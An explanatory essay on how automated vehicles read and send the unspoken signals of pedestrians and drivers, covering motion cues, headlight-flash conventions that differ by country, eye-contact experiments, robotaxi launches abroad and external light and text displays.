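# How autonomous agents should learn the local, unspoken signals of the people around them

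## How drivers and pedestrians signal to each other, and what automation changes

Road users signal to one another when two of them want the same piece of road and no traffic light controls who goes first. Drivers brake early, creep forward, wave, sound the horn or flash their headlights. Pedestrians look, slow down, step toward the kerb or raise a hand. Most of this behaviour isn't in traffic law, and some of it means different things in different places. An automated vehicle, steered and braked by software using sensors, has to take part in these exchanges without a human driver. Companies that developed such vehicles in one country are now taking them to others, where people may signal differently.

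### One crossing, second by second

A woman walks toward the kerb at a junction near a university as a car approaches. There is no traffic light or zebra crossing, the speed limit is 50 km/h, and drivers have priority. This scene is invented, but there are figures for most of its steps. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) recorded 701 encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich. Drivers had priority at five of the sites, and the sixth was a zebra crossing.

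At the start the car is about 70 metres away, travelling at 14 metres per second. The woman, a few steps from the kerb, turns her head toward it, as 89% of the pedestrians in the study did. She is judging whether the time or distance between vehicles is enough for her to cross, which researchers call gap acceptance. The driver sees her look his way, but he can't tell from this whether she wants to cross or is waiting for a friend.

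One second later the pedestrian slows down. She may be letting the driver pass or checking whether he will let her pass. Across the sites, an average of 80% of pedestrians slowed or stopped before crossing.

Two seconds in, with the car about 42 metres away, the driver has to decide whether to change speed or carry on. At the Leeds junction, 30% of vehicles slowed for the pedestrian and 18% sped up, while at the zebra crossing in Munich 73% slowed. This driver brakes, and the woman notices the change in speed, but she still has to work out why. In Leeds, 58% of vehicles slowed for other traffic, which looks much the same to her as slowing to let her cross.

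After three seconds the car is about 30 metres away and still slowing. There is no queue ahead of it, so the pedestrian concludes that the driver has seen her and puts a foot on the road. He takes this as a sign that she will cross, and keeps braking. She crosses in front of him, and he may never stop completely. In Leeds, only 7% of vehicles stopped for the pedestrian being observed.

Drivers and pedestrians rarely made explicit signals in the 701 encounters that Lee and colleagues studied. Observers recorded two headlight flashes and no use of the horn, and about 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture. The team left out eye contact after a pilot showed that roadside observers could not establish it with certainty. They also warn that the roads they studied had speed limits of around 50 km/h. They expect more gestures where people share space at low speed, or where they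 reach a deadlock because their movements haven't settled who goes first.

### Implicit signals, explicit signals and conventions

The driver's braking and the woman's step off the kerb were implicit signals, meaning behaviour that serves another purpose but also shows intention. An explicit signal is an act whose main purpose is to communicate, such as a wave, a horn or a headlight flash. Sheppard, Lee and Lunt (2023), in *Cross-cultural effects on drivers’ use of explicit and implicit communicative cues*, make the same distinction, classing turn signals as explicit and a vehicle's position and speed as implicit. But Dong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues*, also use "implicit" for flashes, gestures and horns.

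The two kinds of signal get their meaning differently. In *Turn Signals Are the Facial Expressions of Automobiles* (1992), the designer Donald Norman points out that facial expressions began as side effects of muscles at work and became signals once other animals started to react to them. Similarly, a driver brakes to avoid hitting someone, and others learn to read the braking as a signal. Part of what they read follows from physics, because a car that slows down will arrive later.

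A headlight flash has no such support. It works only through a convention, a shared way of using and reading a signal that depends on people in that place expecting it. A locale here means a country, city or single district with its own mix of traffic law, road layout and conventions. A misreading happens when someone gives a signal a meaning its sender did not intend, or misses the signal altogether.

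### The headlight flash as a signalling game

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how a signal can acquire a meaning without anyone deciding on it. He used what is now called a signalling game. The sender knows something that the receiver does not, and chooses a signal. The receiver sees the signal and acts. Both do well only if the action suits what the sender knows.

Suppose two cars approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. One driver, the sender, knows whether she will drive on or wait. The other driver sees only whether she flashes her headlights, and must then choose whether to drive on or wait. If one goes and the other waits, both get across with a few seconds' delay. If both wait, they lose more time, and if both go, they meet head-on.

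When two drivers must settle who goes first, a flash of the headlights can mean "I'll wait, you go" or "I'm going, you wait". Both conventions work equally well. Once everyone follows one of them, nobody gains by changing alone, because a driver who flashes in the other sense will either hold up the other car or collide with it. In Lewis's account, a convention lasts because each person expects the others to keep to it and prefers to keep to it as long as they do. A better camera would not help an automated car tell which convention is in force, since the flash looks the same under both. The car can learn this only from the habits of local drivers.

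Norman, who once got a driving licence in Mexico City, writes that in Mexico the first driver to flash their headlights at a narrow bridge means "I got here first, so keep out of my way." In Britain the same flash means "I see you, please go ahead and I will wait." He asks the reader to imagine a Mexican driver meeting a British one, where the outcome depends on which of them flashes.

| Driver who flashes | Driver who sees the flash | Result |
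|---|---|---|
| Mexican: "I am going" | Mexican | The sender crosses, the other waits |
| British: "you go" | British | The sender waits, the other crosses |
| Mexican: "I am going" | British, reads "you go" | Both drive onto the bridge |
| British: "you go" | Mexican, reads "I am going" | Both wait |

The last two rows are both misreadings, so a test that only counted misreadings would score them the same, even though their consequences are very different. When both drivers wait, they lose time, but each can look again. The standoff may drag on, because the Mexican driver will read a second flash from the British driver as another warning, and they could still collide if both lose patience at the same moment. When both drive on, they have only a few seconds to notice and brake.

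Norman's account of the Mexican convention is a recollection, which *Cross-national differences in drivers’ eye contact and traffic violations* (de Winter, Onkhar and Dodou, 2025) dates to the 1950s. The paper tested another of his Mexican stories, that drivers at roundabouts avoid eye contact so that others will give way, in an online survey of 3,857 people in 20 countries. The results partly supported this story. Mexican respondents reported more aggressive driving than those in most other countries, but they tended to avoid eye contact to keep tension down, and many reported making eye contact to assert their right of way. The survey did not cover headlights, so it did not test the bridge story.

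Sources disagree about what it means when drivers in Britain flash their lights. The official Highway Code, under *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, permits a flash only to let others know that you are there. Under the next rule, drivers should never assume that a flash invites them to proceed, which suggests that some people do read it that way. Dong and colleagues, who drew partly on blogs, list the British double flash as a warning, for instance of a fault in one's own car. In their table it is also a warning in Italy, and often an apology or a thank-you in Japan.

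Drivers within one country may not agree either. In a survey of 2,000 Australian drivers reported in *A wave, a honk, or a headlight flash?* (Haghani, 2025), two-thirds took a flash as a warning of police or speed cameras ahead, while almost 10% took it as an invitation to proceed. An engineer could therefore program the most common Australian meaning and still be wrong about the next driver.

Daily Driven's *Gentleman's agreement driving brought to court* (2025) describes a Romanian case in which a driver took an oncoming driver's flash as an offer to yield, drove on, and found the other car facing him in the middle of the junction. He lost his licence and challenged the penalty. The judge held that a flash has no fixed meaning in the traffic regulations and cannot transfer priority. The article also describes gangs who flashed as if to yield, drove into whoever accepted, and then demanded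 compensation. Lewis's game assumes that both players want to avoid a crash. That is true of nearly all drivers, but a vehicle that trusts every flash is vulnerable to the few who want to cause one.

### Two tasks for an automated vehicle

If an automated vehicle replaced the car at the university junction, it would have to interpret the woman's signals and behave in a way she could understand, because a convention can fail if either misreads the other.

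An automated vehicle can misread a driver's signal. If its software was developed where flashing headlights mean "you go", it may pull out in a place where they mean "I am going". People can also misread the vehicle, which is less obvious because the vehicle may not have been signalling deliberately. For example, it might slow down because its software cannot classify something beside a parked van. A pedestrian takes this as yielding and steps out, but once the software has classified the object, the vehicle speeds up again. A human driver could have shaken his head to show that he wasn't yielding.

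Adding new signals does not remove the ambiguity. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which participants rated a pulsing light with a fast sound as the best cue for "I am giving way" and also for "I will start moving".

Drivers' expectations of how a car will move can also vary by country. According to research summarised by Dong and colleagues, British drivers expect a car joining a motorway to speed up on the slip road, while German drivers clearly prefer it to slow down. A car that speeds up to merge may therefore surprise German drivers behind it, even though its movement is unambiguous.

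A vehicle's habits depend on how its developers produce its policy, the learned rule that turns its observations into actions. One method is imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce recorded human behaviour. Such a policy can pick up the conventions of the people in the recordings even if no engineer has written them down. Another is self-play, in which copies of the policy interact in simulation. Since both bridge conventions work equally well, the copies may settle on either, and nothing in the simulation ties their choice to what people do on real roads.

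The difficulty is most acute in zero-shot transfer, which means using a model in a new locale without any training there. A policy that had learned to answer flashes only from British recordings, and then drove in Mexico as Norman describes it, would be in the situation shown in the third row of the table, even if its safety record in Britain were excellent. An agent could revise its guess about the convention as it watches local drivers, but it would have to avoid crashing in the encounters it learns from.

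### Robotaxis in new countries

For most of the history of automated driving, this was a question for researchers because the vehicles stayed where their developers had trained them. That is changing fastest at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its vehicles have driven more than 217 million miles without a human driver, according to company figures reported in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes*. Its rides are mainly in American cities, so the pedestrians and drivers around its vehicles have been mostly American. Waymo has plans for four foreign cities, which were at different stages according to reports from August and September 2026.

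Waymo had aimed to open a commercial service in London in September 2026, but the authorities had not issued a permit by the middle of that month, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026). *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Londoners could already hail an automated car from Uber and Wayve, with a driver on board ready to intervene. Because Wayve is a British company, its London service is a poorer test than Waymo's would be of whether habits learned abroad carry over.

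Tokyo was Waymo's first location outside the United States. The company began testing there in 2025, where traffic drives on the left and the streets are much narrower. It plans to launch a driverless service in 2027 with the taxi app GO and the taxi operator Nihon Kotsu. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Aims to Launch in Tokyo in 2027*, adds that the date depends on regulators' approval and that the fleet would start small and grow to about 100 vehicles.

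Munich is at an earlier stage. In late August 2026, Waymo was preparing to map the city and test with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Carscoops gives the end of 2027 as the target for carrying paying passengers. Waymo tells Singapore residents on its website that it is "on its way" but gives no date.

Neither Munich nor Tokyo is a case of pure zero-shot transfer, since human drivers go first in Munich and testing in Tokyo will have lasted well over a year. But a map of a city's streets does not record what a raised hand means there, and how much of that the testing captures is a separate question.

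### Five views of what the vehicle should do

People working on the problem disagree about how to solve it. Some would rely on motion alone. Pedestrians already decide mostly by a vehicle's speed and distance, so a vehicle that brakes early and plainly needs no other signal. Others would add an external human-machine interface (eHMI), which uses lights, text, symbols or sounds on the outside of the vehicle to communicate its state or intention. Those most impressed by cases like the bridge want the vehicle to learn from local people, either from recordings of them or by adjusting to them as it drives. A simpler proposal is to give one general model the maps and written traffic rules of each new place and let it adapt from those. The most cautious position is that a vehicle should never rely on its reading of a wave or a flash for anyone's safety, and should move only when its own sensors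 show that the way is clear. This is close to the Highway Code's existing advice to human drivers.

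## The view that vehicle motion says enough

Pedestrians often cross in front of drivers they cannot see. At night, or when the sun is on the windscreen, they have only the car's movement to go on, and most manage. Some researchers conclude that an automated vehicle needs no substitute for a driver's face and hands. They expect that if it slows early, stops well short of the crossing and doesn't lurch, people will understand it much as they understand other cars. On this view, the vehicle should learn to move legibly, so that people nearby can soon tell what it is about to do, and to judge from a pedestrian's movement whether she is going to cross.

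The view still has supporters. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) uses a vehicle that only slows and stops as the baseline for judging displays. It cites earlier work in which pedestrians decided mostly by speed, distance and rolling motion, and an argument that the driver's absence does not leave a social gap that needs filling. The paper suggests that displays may not be worth their cost, since they seem to shorten a crossing by about one second.

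### What a pedestrian can work out from a moving car

A pedestrian at the kerb has to judge how soon a car will reach her. If the car keeps its speed, its time to arrival is its distance divided by that speed. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a car 60 metres away will arrive in 4.3 seconds and a car 40 metres away in 2.9 seconds. *Automated Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Yang, 2024) reviews research suggesting that pedestrians generally don't cross when a car is less than 3 seconds away and are likely to cross when it is more than 7 seconds away. These limits vary with age, street width, waiting time and local norms.

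Between the two limits, much depends on whether the car is going to stop. To stop from speed v within distance d, it needs a steady deceleration of v²/2d. From 50 km/h, that is about 1.6 m/s² if the driver starts braking at 60 metres, 2.4 m/s² at 40 metres, and 4.8 m/s² at 20 metres, three times as much as at 60. So a car still doing 50 km/h when it is 20 metres away probably isn't going to stop, and a pedestrian can sense this without calculating it.

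The table gives the speeds of three cars and their distances from the pedestrian, starting when they pass the 60-metre mark at 50 km/h. Two of the cars stop at the crossing and the third drives through.

| Seconds after the 60 m mark | Brakes from 60 m | Brakes from 40 m | Does not brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 km/h, 60 m | 50 km/h, 60 m | 50 km/h, 60 m |
| 1 | 44 km/h, 47 m | 50 km/h, 46 m | 50 km/h, 46 m |
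| 2 | 38 km/h, 35 m | 45 km/h, 33 m | 50 km/h, 32 m |
| 3 | 33 km/h, 26 m | 36 km/h, 21 m | 50 km/h, 18 m |
| 4 | 27 km/h, 17 m | 28 km/h, 12 m | 50 km/h, 4 m |

The pedestrian needs to be able to tell a car that will stop from one that won't. After two seconds, the early braker is 12 km/h slower than the car that drives through, while the late braker is only 5 km/h slower. The late braker slows more sharply, which makes its braking easier to notice, and after 4.3 seconds both cars are down to 25 km/h. But by then the late braker is 10 metres from the pedestrian, compared with 15 for the early braker. The late braker also shows no sign of slowing until its time to arrival has dropped below 3 seconds, and by then the pedestrian has probably decided to wait.

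Stopping short helps for a related reason. While a car keeps its speed, d/v falls by one second every second. If the car brakes steadily to a halt right in front of her, d/v falls half as fast but still reaches zero, and the car seems about to arrive until the last moment. If the driver aims to stop five metres short, d/v begins to rise once the car is within ten metres, because its speed is falling toward zero while the distance is falling only to five metres. She can then see that the car will stop before it reaches her.

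This assumes that the pedestrian notices the change in speed. According to the research Yang reviews, people judge speed poorly from a distance and sometimes step out in front of a fast car because it is still far away. A car that starts braking gently 60 metres away loses only 6 km/h in the first second. The pedestrian may miss that change, though early braking gives her more time to notice the car slowing.

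### When movement becomes a signal

Drivers also use small movements to show what they intend to do. Yang describes observations by Risto and colleagues (2017) in which drivers who meant to yield braked early and kept their speed low, while those who meant to go first rolled slowly forward or maintained their speed. When a car creeps forward at walking speed, d/v indicates that a pedestrian has plenty of time to cross, but she hesitates because she takes the creeping to mean that the driver won't wait.

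Yang's own experiments linked a pedestrian simulator to a driving simulator so that two people could meet in the same virtual street. Drivers' braking and sideways movement influenced pedestrians' decisions more than whether there was a zebra crossing. This supports the motion view, because pedestrians still seem to have wanted to see what the car would do even when a zebra crossing gave them legal priority.

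Schmidt, Terwilliger and colleagues, in *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality*, tested whether pedestrians treat a car's movement as a signal as well as physical motion. Each of 22 participants could cross a virtual street in front of cars that approached in 15 different ways. Some cars slowed from 20 to 3 km/h and rolled on gently. Others behaved unexpectedly, including one that stood six metres away and jerked forward whenever the participant looked at it.

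The odd cars surprised the most people, and participants mostly thought these cars were reacting to them. Three cars all reached 15 km/h and had the same time to arrival, eight seconds, but the one that sped up to reach 15 km/h surprised twice as many participants as the other two. Several participants attributed their surprise to its very slow start, so speeding up may not be the whole explanation. Still, if d/v were all that mattered, the three cars should have seemed alike.

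That result supports the motion view by showing that movement can carry a social meaning without lights or gestures. But the meaning depends partly on what people expect of a car, which can vary by place, as with the British and German drivers who expect opposite things on a slip road.

### How often people use other signals

The main field evidence for relying on motion comes from a study by Lee and colleagues in Leeds, Athens and Munich, where horns, flashed lights and hand gestures were rare. One researcher watched the pedestrian while another watched the driver, and the two filled in a single record afterwards. The researchers made 989 observations and excluded 288 in which the pedestrian and the vehicle didn't interact. The 4% figure for drivers' gestures is based on 475 encounters, because the record of the driver's hands is missing for the rest.

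The team also questioned 144 of the pedestrians just after they had crossed. Those in Leeds and Athens reported relying significantly more on cues from the vehicle, such as its speed and distance, than on cues from the driver, and about half said they had used none from the driver. The difference was not significant in Munich, but only 14 people answered there. Overall, 27% said they had used eye contact to show that they wanted to cross, and the same share said the driver had looked back.

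The roadside observations did not cover eye contact, which a quarter of pedestrians said they had used. The finding that people rarely use explicit signals therefore holds only for horns, headlights and hand gestures.

Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, did code eye contact, using video of busy places where people had to negotiate quickly. They concluded that eye contact plays no major role, that explicit communication is "rare to non-existent", and that pedestrians rely more on how vehicles move. This matches the questionnaire answers from Leeds and Athens. However, a fixed camera can miss a nod or a raised hand that someone standing nearby would see.

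### Differences between Leeds, Athens and Munich

Horns and flashes were about equally rare in all three cities, but the way pedestrians walked varied. At the Athens junction, 56% slowed or stopped before crossing, compared with 78% at the Munich junction and 85% in Leeds. In Athens 38% crossed without stopping, almost the same as in Leeds, while in Munich only 3% did. Pedestrians in Athens were also more likely to say they had used eye contact to show their intention, and to say they had used no information from the car or its driver.

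These differences are poor evidence of national habits. About 83% of the pedestrians observed at the Leeds junction, which is beside a university, looked to be between 18 and 30, compared with 24% in central Athens. Lee and colleagues warn that road design, traffic and weather could also explain some of the differences. The variation within Munich was larger than any difference between the three junctions. Drivers there slowed for 73% of pedestrians at the zebra crossing, 21% at the junction, and none of the 25 people who crossed where there was no junction or marked crossing.

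The figures on walking matter for an automated vehicle even if nobody ever waves at it. If its developers trained it at the Munich junction, where almost everyone stops at some point, it could learn that a person who walks up to the kerb without stopping is about to do something unusual, and brake hard. In Athens or Leeds, it would then brake hard for more than a third of pedestrians. A vehicle trained in Athens might make the opposite mistake in Munich and take a pause at the kerb as a sign that the pedestrian had decided not to cross, when most people there pause before crossing. A vehicle may have to relearn, or at least adjust, how it reads movement from one street to the next.

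Predicting in smaller steps can make the adjustment easier. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026) models a crossing as a sequence of momentary choices to speed up or slow down in front of an approaching automated vehicle. The same researchers had earlier predicted how long a person would wait. A vehicle using the step-by-step approach could revise its forecast while the pedestrian was still on the road, so a wrong first guess about local habits would do less harm.

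### Whether pedestrians can see the driver at all

Many people say that they look drivers in the eye before crossing. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) tested whether pedestrians can do this. They photographed a car from a pedestrian's eye level at six distances between 5 and 30 metres and in nine kinds of light, including glare, tree shadow and night. In one experiment, 180 people judged whether the car had a driver, and in another, 180 people judged whether the driver was looking ahead or at the camera.

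Participants mostly couldn't judge the driver's gaze from the photographs. At 15 metres, 91% of their answers were "I can't see", and even at 5 metres the figure was about 60%. Their definite answers were right only 60% of the time, when guessing between the two options would have given 50%. Before the experiment, 66% said they try to make eye contact when they cross, and 79% believed pedestrians can do so through a windscreen. After looking at the photographs, only 53% still believed this was possible.

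AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that pedestrians usually decide whether to cross before they could see the driver's eyes. They calculate that at 25 mph, more than 99% would have started to cross by then. People who say that eye contact made the car stop may have looked toward the windscreen, seen the car slow down, and connected the two afterwards.

The calculation applies to a car that is still moving at speed. A pedestrian who waits until a car has nearly stopped has more time to look, and the car is closer. Still photographs also leave out head movement, which could help her because a turning head is easier to notice than one that has already turned. The experiment is strong evidence that eye contact can't settle most crossings on ordinary city streets, but it doesn't cover car parks or narrow lanes.

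If pedestrians rarely see the driver, removing the driver should change little. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues tested this at Stanford University in 2015, in *Ghost Driver*. It was the first hidden-driver study in the United States. In these field experiments, a concealed person drives a car that looks driverless. The driver wore a costume shaped like a car seat, looked out through black fabric and steered by the bottom of the wheel. The car had fake sensors and was labelled "Stanford Autonomous Car".

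Cameras recorded 67 people who met the car, 49 of them at a crosswalk by the exit of a car park and 18 at a traffic circle used mainly by cyclists. Of the 30 people the team interviewed, 24 had noticed there was no driver and 26 thought the car was driving itself. Nearly everyone crossed normally, and only two people clearly avoided the car by walking around it.

Those two pedestrians encountered the car on the second day, when its driver had instructions to approach faster, stop later and briefly move off again just as someone was about to cross. They looked for a driver to make sense of the car's behavior. Another pedestrian described starting to cross, seeing the car start too, and stopping to wait. People managed without seeing a driver until the car moved unpredictably.

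The results may make the motion view look stronger than it is. Pedestrians at the crosswalk had right of way and cars leaving the car park had to stop, so people could rely on the rule as well as on the car's movement. The study also took place on a campus in Silicon Valley, where a driverless car was more likely to delight people than worry them. Rothenbücher and colleagues did not run the same car with a visible driver, so it is hard to say whether the small hesitations they filmed were unusual. Later researchers used the method to compare the Netherlands, the United States and Mexico.

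### What eye contact adds when people can see it

The strongest experiment on the other side comes from Delft. In *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety*, Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2022) showed 1,835 people online animated videos of an approaching car and asked them to hold down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. The car approached at 13 km/h, and in most of the videos it braked gently, stopped for about five seconds and drove off again. The videos differed in when the driver turned his head toward the viewer and when he turned it away.

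In one video the driver looked at the viewer as soon as the car began to brake. In another he kept looking ahead until it had stopped. The car moved the same way in both. At the moment it stopped, viewers were holding the key in 50% of trials if the driver had been looking at them while braking, and in 31% if he had not.

The timing of the look also mattered. A driver who turned his head as he braked made people feel safer at that point than one who had stared at them all along. If he looked away when the car stopped, fewer people felt safe than if he had never looked, presumably because they thought he was about to go. These signals come from the driver rather than the car's motion, so they are lost when the driver's seat is empty. Onkhar and colleagues conclude that automated vehicles may need some replacement for eye contact.

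Defenders of the motion view can point to the same data. When the car drove off, people began to let go of the key within about a third of a second, regardless of where the driver was looking. When the car never slowed down, eye contact made little difference. The researchers call motion the more dominant cue, and they chose a low speed because they expected eye contact to matter more at low speeds. At 13 km/h, a car 20 metres away would arrive in about five and a half seconds, which is in the range where pedestrians are unsure. The car also stopped almost 14 metres short, so viewers had reason to wonder whether it was stopping for them.

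People may also feel safer without acting differently. Onkhar and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment by Faas and colleagues, in which 65 people encountered a car they took to be automated. Pedestrians felt safer when the driver made eye contact than when he was reading a newspaper, but they did not start crossing at a significantly different time. A similar experiment with 24 people also found no significant difference in when they decided to cross. Both experiments were small enough that they could have missed a moderate effect. But the 19-point difference in Delft may not carry over to a real kerb, because participants there held down a key in front of a screen and were at no risk of being hit.

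The Delft and MIT experiments seem to conflict because they measured different things. The Delft experiment tested how eye contact affects people when they can see it, while AlAdawy and colleagues at MIT found that they usually can't. Even in Delft, viewers began to react to the driver's gaze only when the car was within 20 to 25 metres, and the researchers note that glare and shadow could make it harder to see on a real road. Together, the findings suggest that a driver's gaze matters mainly when the car is close and slow and its motion hasn't yet made the driver's intention clear.

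### What drivers do when a pedestrian looks at them

Pedestrians' gaze also affects drivers, and an automated vehicle's cameras could detect it. In a French experiment on 2,560 drivers by Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings*, four students waited at pedestrian crossings and either stared at the approaching driver's face or looked just above the driver's head. About 68% of drivers stopped when the student stared, compared with 55% when the student did not.

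Without a stare, 55% of drivers stopped, so the stare added about 13 percentage points. The association's article instead gives 55% as the share who did *not* stop, and Yang gives the share who stopped as 45%, which would make the increase 23 points. But the article also reports that drivers stopped for 65% of the women and 58% of the men, and those rates average out correctly only if 55% stopped without a stare.

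In Beijing the effect was smaller and took a different form. Ren, Jiang and Wang (2016), in *Analysis of the Influence of Pedestrians’ eye Contact on Drivers’ Comfort Boundary*, had a student stand beside a road with a 40 km/h limit and recorded 3,000 passing drivers. When he tried to catch the driver's eye, drivers began to slow about five metres earlier on average, and the median time to collision at that point rose from 3.24 to 3.48 seconds. (One paragraph of the paper swaps the two figures.) Only ten drivers stopped, and the student had stared at just three of them. He was not at a marked crossing and never tried to cross, so drivers had little reason to stop for him. Even so, a vehicle that had learned from French drivers to expect a stop after a stare would have been wrong about nearly every driver on that road.

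In an older experiment, however, drivers slowed more when the pedestrian did *not* look at the car. Katz, Zaidel and Elgrishi (1975) staged 960 crossings at two sites for *An Experimental Study of Driver and Pedestrian Interaction during the Crossing Conflict*, and the difference was statistically significant at only one site. Onkhar and colleagues cite the study as showing the opposite.

Both results make sense if a pedestrian's look can mean either that she wants to cross, which gives the driver a reason to stop, or that she has seen the car and won't walk into its path, which gives him a reason to carry on. If she is looking the other way, he can't count on her to be careful, so he slows down in case she steps out. Gaze alone is therefore a poor signal for an automated vehicle, since slowing down may be the safest response when a pedestrian hasn't looked and also the polite one when she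 has.

None of this shows that gaze influences drivers more than movement does. The people in the French and Chinese experiments stood still, so the researchers didn't compare the effect of staring with that of stepping off the kerb.

### Slow streets, deadlocks and rare signals

Gestures do seem to be more common where traffic is slower than on the 50 km/h roads that Lee and colleagues observed. For *Road user interactions in a shared space setting*, Uttley, Lee and colleagues (2020) carried out similar observations in a station car park in Leeds, where cars generally moved at less than 25 km/h and no clear rule decided who went first. Pedestrians made hand movements in 17% of 66 encounters, and drivers in 12% of the 52 in which observers could see their hands. At the Leeds junction, the figures were 4% and 2%.

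The comparison is useful because the city, the season and several of the researchers were the same, so national habits can't explain the difference. The numbers are small, and some of the gestures in the car park were only thanks, which a vehicle could miss without much harm, but others showed who should go first.

Looking also mattered in the car park, which fits the double meaning of gaze. When pedestrians did not look toward the driver, 15 of 23 drivers slowed without stopping, as if to keep both options open. When pedestrians did look, only 12 of 43 drivers did this, and most either stopped completely or kept their speed. Looking seems to have helped drivers decide what to do, but it made no significant difference to who went first. The number of pedestrians did make a significant difference, with drivers going first in 13 of 48 encounters with someone walking alone and in none of the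 18 encounters with groups. A vehicle could learn this pattern from position and movement, without interpreting gestures.

*Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) offers an explanation for why both sides can find evidence. Its review of earlier studies found that pedestrians first judge a vehicle's intention from speed, distance and gaps, then look for eye contact or a wave to confirm it, particularly when the situation is ambiguous. At 50 km/h the first step is usually enough. In a deadlock, where two stationary road users are each waiting for the other, neither can judge the other's intention from movement or d/v.

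A human driver would break a deadlock with a pedestrian by waving her across. A vehicle that relies on motion can instead creep forward to show that it is about to go, or stay still until she crosses. But creeping forward looks a lot like the restart that confused people at Stanford, and staying still holds up the traffic behind.

A low average rate of gestures is therefore weak evidence of how much they matter. If people wave mainly when movement has failed, the few encounters with a wave will include many of the difficult ones. Lee and colleagues recorded how often gestures occurred, but not what would have happened without them. Even at the 6% rate they found on 50 km/h streets, an automated vehicle that met 200 pedestrians a day would see about 12 gestures.

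The same problem affects how developers train and test such a vehicle. Suppose a model predicts pedestrians from their movement alone and ignores their hands. On streets like those in Lee and colleagues' study, 94% of pedestrians make no gesture, so ignoring hands doesn't make the model's predictions worse in those encounters, and its average score could look excellent. To learn whether it can handle a raised hand, its developers would have to score the other 6% separately, and they would need recordings from car parks and narrow streets to have enough examples.

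## The view that automated vehicles need an external display

When an automated vehicle's movement leaves a pedestrian unsure what it will do, as in a deadlock, supporters of external displays want the vehicle to have a signal designed to show this.

### The case for a designed signal

AlAdawy and colleagues found that people mostly can't see a driver's eyes through a windscreen. A lamp on the outside avoids this problem, and a band of lights around the body is also visible to people beside and behind the vehicle.

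Automated driving software plans its speed ahead, so a display can also announce a stop before the vehicle starts braking. In *External human–machine interfaces*, de Winter and Dodou (2022) describe a virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues in which participants held a button whenever they felt safe to cross. The cars that yielded all began braking 35 metres away, and their displays changed to show this at 50, 35 or 20 metres. Participants felt safe earlier with a display than without one, and the gain was largest when the display changed at 50 metres, before braking began. De Winter and Dodou call this "superhuman performance", because human drivers have no good way to show that they are about to slow down.

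However, a light that changes 15 metres before braking starts has meaning only by convention, like a headlight flash, whereas braking is itself part of stopping. Supporters reply that this convention, unlike the flash, could be the same everywhere. If manufacturers agreed on a new signal with no earlier meaning, each person would have to learn it only once, and vehicles would not have to learn a different way of offering priority in every city.

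Cars have acquired signals like this before. *Road vehicles* (2025), a guidance document from the International Organization for Standardization, traces turn signals to a 1909 patent for hand-shaped lights, which copied drivers' hand signals. Manufacturers then tried mechanical arms and steady lamps in green, yellow or red. Flashing lamps became almost universal on new cars only by 1965. A common signal for yielding is therefore possible, but could take decades.

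Even a perfect display can't help a vehicle interpret a wave or a flash from somebody else. A display can answer a gesture, but the vehicle has to recognise the gesture first. In an experiment by Epke and colleagues, which de Winter and Dodou also describe, a simulated vehicle displayed "I SEE YOU" when a pedestrian gestured at it, and participants stopped gesturing sooner.

### The main designs

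*Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviewed 620 publications from 2014 to 2025. Of these, 163 dealt with lights, 153 with screens, 47 with human-like features such as animated eyes, 44 with sounds and 37 with projections.

| Design | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Light band | A strip that pulses when the vehicle yields | People have to learn what the pulse means |
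| Text | WALK, BRAKING or AFTER YOU on a screen | People have to know the language and look closely |
| Symbol | A walking figure or a raised hand | It may refer to the pedestrian or to the car |
| Projection | A zebra crossing on the road ahead | Poor light or weather can hide it |
| Sound | A spoken "Stopping" | Traffic noise can drown it out |
| Frontal brake light | A lamp on the grille that lights during braking | A car that brakes may not stop |

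Some designs combine several types of display. In *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a light band is solid while the vehicle cruises and sweeps inward as it brakes for a pedestrian. Once stopped, the vehicle projects a zebra crossing onto the road.

Light bands also use different codes. The examples in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) include yellow dots, flashing turquoise, a slow blue-green flash above the windscreen, and a red and green pair. Someone who has learned one of these codes may not understand another, so the claim that people need to learn only once holds only if manufacturers use the same code.

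### Whether the message is about the car or the pedestrian

A message can describe the vehicle ("braking") or instruct the pedestrian ("walk"). Researchers call the first kind allocentric and the second egocentric. Eisma, Reiff and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds in *External human-machine interfaces*, using photographs of a car with one of six messages on its bumper. The 103 participants, all students in Delft, pressed a key as quickly as possible to show whether they could cross.

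Participants rated WALK and DON'T WALK as clearer than BRAKING, DRIVING, GO and STOP. They also responded to the first two faster than to BRAKING or STOP, and agreed more about what to do. GO and STOP could refer to either the car or the pedestrian. Most participants crossed when they saw GO and waited when they saw STOP, taking the words as instructions to themselves. But in an earlier study by Fridman and colleagues, which the paper cites, most people read STOP as meaning that the car would stop and they could cross. The headlight flash is ambiguous in the same way, as is a green lamp on the front of a car.

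The clearest messages in this experiment were instructions such as WALK, which most guidance advises against. A pedestrian who obeys one may step in front of a second car in the next lane, and someone else may think the message is for them. The manufacturer might also be liable if a person followed the instruction and was hit. The photographs showed no second car or other pedestrian, so the experiment tested how easily people understood an instruction but not whether it was safe to give one.

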